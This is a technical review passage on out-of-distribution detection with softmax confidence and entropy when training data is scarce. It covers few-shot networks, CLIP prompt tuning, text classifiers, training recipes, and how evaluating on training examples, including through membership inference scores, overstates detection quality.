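An unknown query can also get a confident answer because it resembles a known class. In *Reconstruction guided Meta-learning for Few Shot Open Set Recognition*, Nag, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2021) give the example of a classifier for dogs, birds and trucks that confidently labels a picture of a cat as a dog. They use this example to criticise an earlier method that trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for queries that belong to none of them.

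### Queries from other classes of the same dataset

Few-shot researchers have used two kinds of unknown query. The first comes from the same dataset as the support set but belongs to a class that the support set doesn't include. Kvinge and colleagues call this out-of-support, and others call it out-of-episode. If the support set contains Newfoundlands and pugs, a Labrador is out-of-support. Detecting these queries is near-OOD detection, and what counts as OOD changes with every episode. The second kind of query comes from a different dataset.

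Wang, Vicol and colleagues raised the out-of-episode problem in a 2019 paper, *Out-of-distribution detection in few-shot classification*. Kvinge and colleagues report that Wang's group tried a version of MSP on a prototypical network and that it performed poorly, but they give no figure. Wang's group proposed two other scores. One is the distance to the nearest class average, which keeps the information that the softmax discards. The other comes from a small network trained to predict whether a query belongs with a given average.

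Kvinge and colleagues tested both scores in 2021 on 1,000 episodes per dataset. Each episode had five classes with five examples each, 40 queries from those classes and 40 from others. Their own method adds an extra point to the softmax, usually the origin of the feature space, and uses that point's probability as the OOD score. A "centred" version uses the average of all support and query features as the extra point.

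They also tried adding an extra class at a fixed distance from every query, which restores some of the lost information. In the example with plain distances, if the fixed distance is 3, the extra class gets a probability of 0.13 for the real example of class A and 0.76 for the distant query.

The table gives AUROCs for five examples per class. In the first two rows, the network trained on other classes of the same dataset. In the rest, it trained on ImageNet.

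| Support set and queries | Nearest average | Extra point at origin | Extra point, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 90.2% | 88.4% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 89.2% | 90.6% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet, other classes | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, after ImageNet | 80.1% | 74.3% | 80.6% |
| Omniglot, after ImageNet | 85.5% | 74.6% | 82.1% |
| Textures, after ImageNet | 72.7% | 75.2% | 82.3% |
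| Aircraft models, after ImageNet | 59.4% | 53.8% | 61.8% |

The AUROC of the nearest-average score ranges from 59.4% to 95.0%, even though the number of examples is the same in every row. The highest figure is probably inflated, because the network's initial weights came from standard ImageNet training, which would have included the test classes. A network trained on ImageNet may never have learned to represent the details that distinguish aircraft models, because those details matter little for telling ImageNet's classes apart.

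Detection also depends on the network. When Kvinge and colleagues replaced their 18-layer network with a four-layer one, the AUROC of the nearest-average score fell from 88.6% to 67.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 89.2% to 66.7% on birds, again with five examples per class.

Snell and Zemel (2020), in *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes*, ran a similar test with 75 queries from the five support classes and 75 from five others. Their classifier is a Gaussian process, which places a probability distribution over possible classification functions and averages over those that fit the support set. It generally had the highest AUROC among the few-shot methods they compared. However, they scored queries by the largest logit instead of MSP, so their result is little evidence about MSP. In a prototypical network, whose logits are negative distances,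 the largest logit ranks queries by their distance to the nearest class average.

### MSP and entropy with five and ten examples

In *HyperMix*, Mehta, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured MSP over 400 episodes, each with five classes and 20 queries, half of which came from other classes of the same dataset. They tested prototypical networks, ordinary fine-tuning and a hypernetwork, which is a second network that produces the classifier's last-layer weights from the support examples. Their improved hypernetwork, also called HyperMix, trains on blended images and on examples from outside each training episode.

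The table gives AUROCs for five and ten examples per class. MiniImageNet is a set of 100 ImageNet classes, split the same way as CIFAR-FS.

| Classifier and score | CIFAR-FS, n = 5 | CIFAR-FS, n = 10 | MiniImageNet, n = 5 | MiniImageNet, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, MSP | 72.0% | 74.3% | – | – |
| Prototypical network, MSP | 75.4% | 75.6% | – | – |
| Hypernetwork, MSP | 78.4% | 81.4% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
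| Hypernetwork, entropy | 69.7% | 71.9% | 62.7% | – |
| Hypernetwork, Mahalanobis | 63.7% | 67.5% | 61.0% | 63.6% |
| HyperMix, MSP | 82.4% | 83.2% | 75.0% | 77.5% |

Doubling the number of examples raised MSP's AUROC by 0.1 to 3.0 points. The change for the prototypical network was smaller than the margin of error. The hypernetwork gained most, but Mehta and colleagues also used the larger support sets when they trained it, so the extra examples at test time may not explain the whole gain.

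Small gains are plausible for a classifier based on class averages. If the features vary independently within a class, estimating the class average from n examples increases the expected squared distance between a new example and that average by a fraction 1/n, which is 100% for one example, 20% for five and 10% for ten. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few examples. Classification accuracy follows this pattern. In results that Snell and Zemel quote, a prototypical network classified 44.2% of MiniImageNet queries correctly with one example per class and 64.1% with five.

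Entropy did about nine or ten points worse than MSP with the same hypernetwork, a much larger gap than the one or two points on ImageNet. This is possibly because many of the unknown queries each resembled two of the five known classes, which produces a low MSP but only moderate entropy. The table omits the published entropy figure for MiniImageNet at n = 10 because it is identical to the CIFAR-FS figure, including the margin of error, and is probably a copying mistake.

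The Mahalanobis detector did even worse. Mehta and colleagues blame its covariance matrix, which it estimates from 25 or 50 examples with 640 features each. Of the detectors that need no special training, only ODIN matched MSP, to within half a point.

Wrong labels do more harm in such small support sets. Mehta and colleagues replaced some of the support images with images from other classes and kept the original labels. With the hypernetwork on CIFAR-FS, replacing 10% of the images lowered MSP's AUROC to 79.9%, and replacing 40% lowered it to 63.9%. If these tests used ten examples per class, as seems likely from the figures, one wrong image per class lowered AUROC by about 1.5 points and four lowered it by about 17.5.

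All three studies drew their queries from the same dataset as the support set. In Kvinge and colleagues' transfer tests, both came from the new dataset. The figures below for queries from other datasets come from more recent work with networks trained on images and text together.

### Softmax over image-text similarities

Most of this work uses CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to place the feature vectors of images and their captions close together. To build a classifier, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a pug" for each class. CLIP assigns an image to the class whose phrase vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector.

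Applying the softmax to these similarities gives class probabilities, and the highest of them is an OOD score called maximum concept matching (MCM). It is MSP with the similarities as logits:

$$\text{MCM}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where s<sub>k</sub> is the similarity between the image and the phrase for class k. Detection with MCM alone is "zero-shot", which *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines as requiring no further training on ID data. The user still has to supply the class names.

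*FA* (Lu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) sets the temperature τ to 1 for detection, which is high for cosine similarities. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to one of 1,000 classes and 0.20 to the others. The highest probability is 0.957 with τ = 0.01 but only 0.0011 with τ = 1, barely above the 0.001 of a uniform distribution. MCM values are therefore useful for ranking images but not as estimates of confidence.

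The high temperature also makes the score less sensitive to similar classes. If a second class also has a similarity of 0.30, the highest probability drops from 0.957 to 0.489 with τ = 0.01, but with τ = 1 it drops by only about 0.01% in relative terms. This could help on ImageNet, where similar classes lower the ordinary MSP of ID images.

### Zero, one and sixteen examples

The simplest way to adapt CLIP to a few examples is CoOp, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from the labelled images. Both encoders stay fixed, so training changes only a few thousand numbers. Lu and colleagues tested CoOp on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, with plants (iNaturalist), scenes (SUN and Places) and textures as OOD data. The table gives MCM's AUROC. The CoOp figures are averages over four training runs.

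| OOD data | Zero-shot | CoOp, n = 1 | CoOp, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94.2% | 91.5% | 93.4% |
| SUN | 92.6% | 91.7% | 92.6% |
| Places | 90.1% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| Textures | 85.8% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| Average | 90.7% | 90.0% | 91.5% |

With one example per class, MCM's detection was slightly worse on average than with the class names alone, and with 16 it was slightly better. The whole gain at 16 examples came from the textures dataset. On the two scene datasets, using 16 examples per class (16,000 labelled images in total) left the AUROC unchanged, and on iNaturalist the AUROC was still lower than with the class names alone.

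FPR95, with ID as the positive class, followed the same pattern, rising from 42.6% to 44.2% with one example and falling to 37.9% with 16. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports nearly the same results for CoOp with 16 examples, an AUROC of 91.6% and an FPR95 of 37.5%.

CoOp is trained to improve classification accuracy, which rose from 67.4% with one example per class to 69.7% with four and 71.0% with 16. *Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that such methods usually optimise ID accuracy without considering OOD inputs. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that learning phrases with the cross-entropy loss does not necessarily improve detection.

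Other methods change training to improve detection. LoCoOp and SCT use, as substitute OOD data, parts of the training images that don't show the labelled object. IDLike constructs artificial OOD examples that resemble the training images, and NegPrompt learns phrases that describe what each class is not. FA, the method of Lu and colleagues, keeps a fixed copy of the original phrases in the softmax denominator, so the learned phrases have to match the ID images better than the originals. The table gives averages over the same four OOD datasets, using MCM for CoOp, LoCoOp, SCT and FA.

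| Method | AUROC, n = 1 | AUROC, n = 16 | FPR95, n = 1 | FPR95, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 90.0% | 91.5% | 44.2% | 37.9% |
| LoCoOp | 91.6% | 92.5% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| SCT | 91.3% | 92.4% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| IDLike | 91.9% | 90.5% | 36.4% | 41.2% |
| NegPrompt | 81.1% | 90.6% | 62.1% | 37.3% |
| FA | 93.3% | 93.8% | 31.4% | 29.1% |

Increasing the number of examples per class from one to 16 raised the AUROC by 0.5 to 1.5 points for four of the six methods. NegPrompt gained 9.4 points but started from a much lower AUROC. IDLike got worse, although its drop was only slightly larger than the variation between runs at n = 1. For FA, the training loss mattered more than the number of examples. Its AUROC was 93.3% with one example per class and its own loss, but 91.0% with 16 examples and the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

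Results at two widely spaced values of n give little information about the values between them. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) tests several values of n and finds that CoOp and LoCoOp often do worse than a zero-shot version of MCM that also examines separate regions of the image. More recent results remain in the same range. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) reports an AUROC of 93.8% for FA combined with the paper's own method.

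These averages would be lower with harder OOD data. Some SUN images show objects from ImageNet's own classes, so Lu and colleagues also used three cleaner datasets. With 16 examples per class, CoOp's AUROC was 92.0% on OpenImage-O, 81.3% on ImageNet-O and 73.0% on NINCO.

### Why these results do not extend the earlier curves

These figures don't belong on the curves for networks trained from scratch on 50 to 500 examples per class. At n = 0, such a network has random weights, so it has no basis for telling ID from OOD inputs. CLIP has an average AUROC of 90.7% at n = 0 because it learned from about 400 million image-caption pairs, many of which probably show ImageNet's classes.

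Zero-shot CLIP can detect out-of-distribution images better than a classifier trained on hundreds of labelled images per class. With Huang and Li's classifier, which was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with at least 700 images per class, MSP had an average FPR95 of 76.9% on plants, scenes and textures. Zero-shot MCM had 42.6% on the same kinds of images. This is only a rough comparison because the networks and softmax temperatures differ.

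OOD also means something different for CLIP. Its training data probably included many plants and landscapes, so they are OOD only because the user's list of classes leaves them out. A network trained from scratch on ImageNet has had no such training on the classes outside its list.

Pretraining does not guarantee good detection, however. With 16 examples per class, CoOp's average AUROC was 93.9% when the ID data was UCF101, a dataset of human actions, but 48.3% when it was EuroSAT, a dataset of small satellite images. With EuroSAT as the ID data and iNaturalist's plants as the OOD data, it was 32.0%. This may be partly because EuroSAT's class names include forest, river, highway and herbaceous vegetation, and an ordinary photograph of a plant or road may match those words better than a blurry satellite image does. FA reached 90.6% with the same number of satellite images, so CLIP's features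 contain enough information to separate them from the photographs.

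## Cases where more training data does not improve detection

Cutting the training set usually makes MSP and entropy worse detectors, but there are exceptions. Tajwar and colleagues tested 16 pairs of ID and OOD data, and one had a slightly higher AUROC with a tenth of the training images. Raina and Schmah's network detected Omniglot better when trained on 80 digits per class than on 400. These exceptions may be due to chance in a single network or test set, or more data may sometimes make detection worse.

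*Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) reports that uncertainty estimates on OOD text can get worse as the training set grows.

### Text classifiers in three languages

Ulmer and colleagues trained networks on samples of different sizes from three datasets.

| Task | Training sequences | OOD test data |
|---|---|---|
| English: recognise the intent of a voice command | 10,000, 12,500 or 15,000 | 1,000 commands with unknown intents |
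| Danish: find names in news text | 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 | 109 tweets |
| Finnish: label each word's part of speech | 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 | 2,122 texts from hospital records, forums, tweets and poetry |

The models were several kinds of LSTM trained from scratch and fine-tuned versions of BERT. An LSTM is a network that reads text one token at a time, and BERT is a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. In the Danish and Finnish tasks, the network labels every token, and a sentence's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

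The samples kept roughly the same mix of labels and sentence lengths as the full datasets, and each network received the same number of weight updates at every sample size. A Danish BERT model therefore processed each sentence about 88 times when trained on 1,000 sentences, but only about 22 times when trained on 4,000. The researchers chose the training settings using the full datasets, which could favour the larger samples.

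They plotted the AUROC of MSP, predictive entropy and other scores at every training set size, but listed figures only for each network's best score at the largest size. The table gives those figures for four of the networks. The ensemble averages ten LSTMs, Variational BERT averages ten predictions made with dropout switched on, and DDU BERT also has a score based on Gaussian distributions fitted to its features.

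| Task | Single LSTM | LSTM ensemble | Variational BERT | DDU BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 92% | 80% | 88% |
| Danish | 50% | 60% | 86% | 86% |
| Finnish | 63% | 67% | 64% | 61% |

More training data had a different effect in each language. On Danish, both BERT models and SNGP BERT got better at detecting tweets as the training set grew. SNGP BERT, whose output layer is designed to become less certain far from the training data, improved mostly when scored with MSP or entropy. On Finnish, AUROC stayed almost the same at all three training set sizes. On English, it also changed little, except that Variational BERT got worse with more data. Different scores from the same network often gave similar results, so MSP and entropy mostly followed the same trends.

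Variational BERT's decline in detection on the English dataset is weak evidence that more training data harms detection. Its accuracy also fell as the training set grew, averaging 45% at the largest size, with a standard deviation of 16 points across runs. Three other types of network failed to train on this dataset at all. Unstable training seems at least as likely an explanation as the overfitting that Ulmer and colleagues suspect, because more data normally reduces overfitting.

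The cuts in training data were also mild, which makes the flat curves less surprising. English has about 150 intents, so the number of examples per class fell only from about 100 to 67. Cutting the CIFAR-100 training set to a tenth had lowered MSP's AUROC by 18 points. If AUROC fell by the same amount with each equal proportional cut, it would drop about 3 points for a cut to two thirds, 5.5 for a cut to a half and 11 for a cut to a quarter. A 3-point change is hard to see in the English plots, where the researchers shifted the plotted points slightly at random to keep them from overlapping.

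For Danish and Finnish, the number of sentences is a poor guide to the number of examples per class. Each sentence contains many labelled tokens, and most Danish tokens have the label for "not a name". A thousand sentences may therefore contain thousands of examples of that label but very few of a rare type of name.

### Ranking errors and detecting OOD text

The claim that more data makes uncertainty worse rests mainly on Kendall's τ, a measure of whether a network is more uncertain where its loss is higher. For every pair of tokens or sentences, one checks whether the one with the higher uncertainty also has the higher loss. Without ties,

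$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The coefficient τ runs from −1 to 1. When Ulmer and colleagues compute τ on OOD text, they compare OOD tokens or sentences only with each other, whereas AUROC compares OOD inputs with ID inputs, so the two measures can move in opposite directions.

Suppose three ID sentences have entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.65, and three tweets have entropies of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and losses of 1, 2 and 3. The tweets' entropies are in the same order as their losses, so τ is 1. The AUROC is 7/9, or 78%. If more training changes only the tweets' entropies, to 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, τ falls to −1 but the AUROC rises to 100%.

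The Danish networks differ in a similar way. At the largest training size, DDU BERT's best token-level τ fell from 0.56 on news to 0.25 on tweets, while the single LSTM's fell only from 0.50 to 0.47. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that LSTMs give more reliable uncertainty on OOD data. But the LSTM's uncertainty was no better than chance at telling tweets from news, with an AUROC of 50%, compared with 86% for DDU BERT.

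The researchers also tracked τ on the Danish tweets during training. The networks with the least training data had the highest values for DDU BERT on tokens and sentences, and for the LSTM on sentences. In some networks, τ started high and fell as they fitted the training data. Here τ measures how well uncertainty predicts errors within OOD text, so these results do not show that OOD detection declined. The BERT models' AUROC on Danish rose over the same range of training sizes.

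The sentence-level values are also hard to interpret. Many are negative, and Ulmer and colleagues take this to mean that higher uncertainty goes with higher loss, but their definition implies the reverse. With only 109 tweets, τ has a standard error of about 0.065 when uncertainty and loss are unrelated, so small differences between training sizes could be due to chance.

Ulmer and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning on more data makes BERT forget features that would otherwise raise its uncertainty on OOD text. If forgetting lowered uncertainty on the tweets overall, their AUROC should have fallen too, unless uncertainty on the news fell even more. A drop in τ but not in AUROC fits better with a network that is still more uncertain on tweets than on news, but whose uncertainty no longer indicates which tokens in the tweets it will misclassify.

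### Training recipes and the link with accuracy

More data usually raises accuracy, but higher accuracy does not always improve detection. Among the 56 ImageNet classifiers that Krumpl and colleagues studied, average AUROC declined slightly once accuracy passed that of the standard ResNet-50. AUROC dropped much more for some training recipes.

| Training recipe | ID accuracy | Average AUROC, 21 detectors |
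|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 54.6% | 71% |
| The same procedure without adversarial changes | 75.9% | 89% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 90% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 80% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74% |

AugMix blends several altered copies of one image. MixUp blends two different images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the pasted area. TorchVision 2, which combines MixUp and CutMix with other techniques, had the highest accuracy in the table but almost the lowest AUROC. AugMix and MixUp had nearly equal accuracy, but their AUROCs differed by six points. A1 and A1h, two recipes from the timm library of image models, both reached about 80.1% accuracy, but their AUROCs differed by nine points.

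Training with mixed labels discourages large logit differences. With an ordinary label, a larger logit difference always lowers the loss on a correctly classified example. If an image is labeled 70% one class and 30% another, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. With two classes, that is a logit difference of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and any larger difference raises the loss. This probably helps explain why Krumpl and colleagues found narrower ranges of maximum logits in networks trained with mixed labels, with more overlap between ImageNet and the plants and animals of iNaturalist. FPR95 using the maximum logit was 30.6% for the standard network, 57.7% with MixUp, 70.9% with CutMix and 77.5% with TorchVision 2.

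It is less clear how much MSP declines, because Krumpl and colleagues plot its results at high accuracy without giving a figure for the fall. The AUROC of GEN, which uses the same probabilities, hardly falls, so MSP may not share the maximum logit's large drops. MSP ranks low on average among the 21 detectors, but this study shows mediocre performance across many training recipes more clearly than a collapse under the newest ones.

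Detection also depends on how well the training recipe suits the detector. In an analysis of AUROC variance, the combination of classifier and detector accounted for 21%, compared with 10% for the classifier alone and 7% for the detector alone. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%.

Because n was the same for every classifier, these results concern the link between accuracy and detection, not the effect of n. They still matter for small datasets, since a training recipe that recovers accuracy by heavily mixing images and labels could make some detectors worse.

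### Features that miss the difference

Training encourages a classifier to learn only the features that separate its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this makes some OOD inputs undetectable from the classifier's features or confidence. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%.

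MSP and entropy have the same limit because the network computes its probabilities from those features. More photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks would do little to train the network to distinguish cats from dogs. Adding dogs as a class would do so, but that changes the task instead of raising n.

To estimate how much information is missing, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features to separate the two. A real detector has no labelled OOD examples, so they treat this "oracle" as the best that any feature-based method could do. Its error was largest on difficult near-OOD data. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet-1k.

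The researchers' term "irreducible" is too strong for this error, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, and earlier layers may keep information that the last layer discards. The oracle still helps distinguish cases where the information is hard to find in the features from cases where the detector fails to use it. When the researchers used OOD data to choose the most useful directions in the feature space, the Mahalanobis detector gained more than ten points on average. Those directions did not transfer well between OOD datasets, so a user can't choose them in advance.

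More examples also cannot remove the uncertainty about an input that fits several classes. A photograph of a desk with a monitor on it may fit two ImageNet classes equally well. If half of such photographs have each label, an ideal classifier trained on unlimited data would still give each class a probability of 0.5. The photograph would then have an MSP of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though it is ID. Scores based on the logits separated ImageNet photographs that fit several labels from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Ulmer and colleagues saw a related pattern in individual Finnish sentences, where most of the entropy seemed to come from ambiguity in the data and little from disagreement between a network's predictions.

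Detection can also fail because the model makes confident predictions on OOD inputs. BART, a pretrained language model, had 96.3% accuracy at judging whether one sentence of the MultiNLI dataset follows from another. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ID examples, MSP and similar scores also accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI. SNLI is a similar dataset with the same three answers, so many of the confident predictions on it may have been correct. A detector that flagged these examples would identify text from a different source but might reject useful answers.

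Li and colleagues also compared models of different sizes with different amounts of pretraining data. Larger models and more pretraining generally improved detection, but the error left by the oracle on ImageNet-OOD shrank very slowly. In these results, detection levels off with scale rather than getting worse.

### A Bayesian score that worsens as n grows

In one experiment, Li and colleagues varied the amount of training data for a fixed set of classes. They took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, trained only a last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and averaged its predictions over a probability distribution for the layer's weights. As the training set grew, that distribution narrowed and OOD detection with the averaged MSP got worse.

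The mechanism is easiest to see with two classes. Let m be the average difference between the logits and v its variance over the possible weights. A standard approximation for the averaged probability of the first class is

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\right)}$$

A large v pulls the probability towards one half. In an invented example, an ID input has m = 4 and v = 1, and an OOD input with unfamiliar features has m = 5 and v = 40. Their averaged MSPs are 0.97 and 0.77, so the score ranks them correctly. With a hundred times as much training data, v falls to roughly a hundredth for both inputs. The MSPs become 0.982 and 0.991, so the score now ranks the OOD input as more likely to be ID than the ID input.

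Ordinary MSP uses one set of weights and ignores v, so it would have ranked these two inputs wrongly at both training-set sizes. In the experiment, too, detection with Bayesian averaging fell towards the level of a single network. The extra data removed an advantage of Bayesian averaging but did not make single-network MSP worse.

Li and colleagues generalise this result, saying that Bayesian methods and ensembles get worse at detection as ID data accumulates. In Raina and Schmah's MNIST experiments, however, a Bayesian network detected OOD images better with 400 digits per class than with 40. That network learned its features from the digits, so extra data could improve them, whereas Li and colleagues kept the features fixed and changed only the last layer. More data can therefore worsen detection by reducing weight uncertainty, but it can also improve the features enough to outweigh this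 effect.

### What could make the curve turn down

Growing overconfidence is the most common explanation for worse detection, but higher confidence on OOD inputs does not by itself make detection worse. Suppose ID and OOD confidence scores both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1. If more data raises the ID mean from 2 to 4 and the OOD mean from 1 to 2, the AUROC rises from 76% to 92%. If still more data raises the means to 5 and 4, the AUROC drops back to 76%. OOD confidence rose at both steps, but detection got worse only when OOD confidence rose faster than ID confidence. To test this explanation, researchers would need to report ID and OOD scores at every training set size.

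Features that don't distinguish ID from OOD inputs better explain why detection stays poor as training data grows than why it gets worse. They could also make it worse if fine-tuning on more data removed useful pretrained features, as Ulmer and colleagues suggest. Fitting Li and colleagues' oracle at each training size would help show whether the features or the confidence score caused the decline. If the oracle stayed accurate while MSP got worse, the features would still contain the information needed for detection, and the confidence score would be losing it. If both got worse, the features would be the more likely cause. Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiments with the oracle vary the model and OOD dataset but not n, so they can't show why detection gets worse as n increases.

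Detection on Finnish may also be poor because the OOD texts use the same part-of-speech labels as the training data and contain many ordinary words. More training data should make a tagger more confident on these words wherever they appear. DDU BERT's accuracy fell only from 87% on ID text to 81% on OOD text, so confident predictions were usually right. English is the only one of the three tasks whose OOD inputs belong to unknown classes, and every network that trained well enough to be included reached an AUROC of at least 80% on it.

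Noise from small OOD test sets can explain some reversals but not the main differences between networks. With 109 tweets, a Danish AUROC has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points, however many ID sentences there are. For English, with 1,000 OOD commands, it is about 0.7 points. The published standard deviations don't include this error because they measure variation across random seeds on the same tweets. An error of this size could hide a small change between two training sizes or make one appear, though it would partly cancel because both networks are tested on the same tweets. It is too small to explain the 36-point gap between the single LSTM and DDU BERT on Danish.

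## Why results on training data mislead

A user with only five labelled examples per class may want to train on all of them and then reuse them as the in-distribution data when testing the detector. The detector will then usually look better than it is, because the network has already fitted those examples. This overestimate is often much larger with a small training set than with a large one.

### Three groups of inputs and three AUROCs

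A full test of a detector needs training examples, held-out in-distribution examples, and out-of-distribution inputs. Each pair of these groups has its own AUROC.

| AUROC | Group that should look more ID | Other group | Value for a sound detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-test | training examples | held-out ID examples | near 50% |
| Train-OOD | training examples | OOD inputs | high |
| Test-OOD | held-out ID examples | OOD inputs | high |

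A deployed detector has to separate OOD inputs from new ID inputs, and only test-OOD AUROC measures this. Train-OOD AUROC compares training examples with OOD inputs, which come from another distribution and were also not used to train the network. Held-out ID examples differ from training examples only in the second way. If train-test AUROC is almost as high as train-OOD AUROC, a low score mostly means that the network has not trained on the input, whether or not the input is OOD.

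MSP and entropy can't distinguish uncertainty caused by too few training examples from uncertainty caused by an OOD input. Li and colleagues point out that predictive uncertainty is about which class label is correct, not whether the input is OOD. A network that has learned "dog" from five photographs may assign low confidence to a sixth dog for much the same reason it does to a fox.

### The same detector with more and less data

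The following invented example uses MSP on the log-odds scale, log(MSP/(1 − MSP)), which keeps the order of the scores but spreads out those close to 1. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 2. The AUROC between a group with mean μ₁ and one with mean μ₂ is then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the example, less training data lowers only the mean score of the held-out ID examples.

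| | Much data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, training examples | 6 | 6 |
| Mean score, held-out ID examples | 5.5 | 3 |
| Mean score, OOD inputs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Train-test AUROC | 57% | 86% |
| Train-OOD AUROC | 94% | 94% |
| Test-OOD AUROC | 92% | 70% |

A researcher who compared only training examples with OOD inputs would conclude that the smaller training set did not hurt detection, even though the detector's real AUROC fell by 22 points.

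A threshold based on the training scores fails in the same way. To accept 95% of the training examples, it must be 6 − 1.645 × 2 = 2.71. This threshold rejects 8% of held-out ID inputs when there is a lot of training data, but 44% when there is little. It rejects 73% of OOD inputs in both cases, so the user can't detect the additional rejected ID inputs from the training or OOD scores.

Setting the threshold on held-out data corrects the false alarm rate but doesn't make the detector better at separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. With little training data, a threshold that accepts 95% of held-out in-distribution inputs also accepts 81% of out-of-distribution inputs, compared with 36% with plenty of training data.

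### All three AUROCs from one to 5,000 examples per class

In *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) measured all three AUROCs with both MSP and entropy. He trained small convolutional networks from scratch at nine training-set sizes, from one to 5,000 examples per class. He used MNIST as OOD data for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, and SVHN for those trained on CIFAR-10. At each size he drew five random training sets and trained one model on each. He compared an ordinary softmax network with six other methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of five networks and DUQ.

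| AUROC | Change as n rises from 1 to 5,000 |
|---|---|
| Train-test | starts high and falls steadily for all methods |
| Train-OOD | starts high and falls for most methods, stays almost constant for ensembles, rises for DUQ and a gradient-based score |
| Test-OOD | rises, more clearly with entropy than with MSP |

These trends are more misleading than the invented example, in which train-OOD AUROC stayed the same. Most methods seemed to detect OOD inputs best with the fewest examples when judged on training examples, but detection improved as n rose when judged on held-out ID examples.

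At small n, held-out ID images were easy to tell from training images, just as OOD images were. The high train-OOD AUROC at those sizes is therefore weak evidence that the networks had picked up anything specific to the OOD images, although Valdenegro-Toro attributes it to how different those images are from what the network has learned.

Valdenegro-Toro presented the study as a workshop poster, and it covers only two pairs of ID and OOD data. He plots the AUROCs without listing them, so the study establishes the direction of the trends better than their size. The number of weight updates also changed with n, the number of training examples per class. With 100 passes in batches of 64, a network with one example per class received 100 updates and one with 5,000 received about 78,000. That difference could affect the trends, but not the comparison of the three groups at a given n, because the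 same network produced all their scores.

Results on training data also mislead about calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Except for the gradient-based score, the methods were well calibrated on their training data at every size but poorly calibrated on test data when n was small.

Other studies of training-set size leave out the training scores. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) finds that held-out ID images become easier to separate from two OOD sets as the training set grows. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that mutual information, the score based on disagreement, rose on held-out images until the training set reached about a thousand images and then fell. When they trained large fully connected networks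 on few CIFAR-10 images, the test-OOD AUROC against SVHN was below 50%. Training on less data does not always make a network more uncertain on new inputs, so researchers have to measure the held-out scores.

### Membership inference measures the train-test gap

A membership inference attack is a method for guessing whether a given example was in a network's training set. Such attacks matter for privacy because knowing that a person's record was in a hospital's training data can reveal something about that person. The simplest attacks label an input as a training example if its MSP is high or its entropy is low, so their AUROC is the train-test AUROC.

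*To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2021) tested these attacks on four networks. Three were CIFAR-10 networks with 1,250 training images per class. The fourth, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, had about 69 images for each of 120 dog breeds.

| Network and ID data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Train-test AUROC, MSP | Train-test AUROC, entropy |
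|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 59.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 69.4% | 77.5% | 76.5% |
| EfficientNetB0, CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-50, Stanford Dogs | 98.5% | 59.7% | 78.1% | 78.2% |

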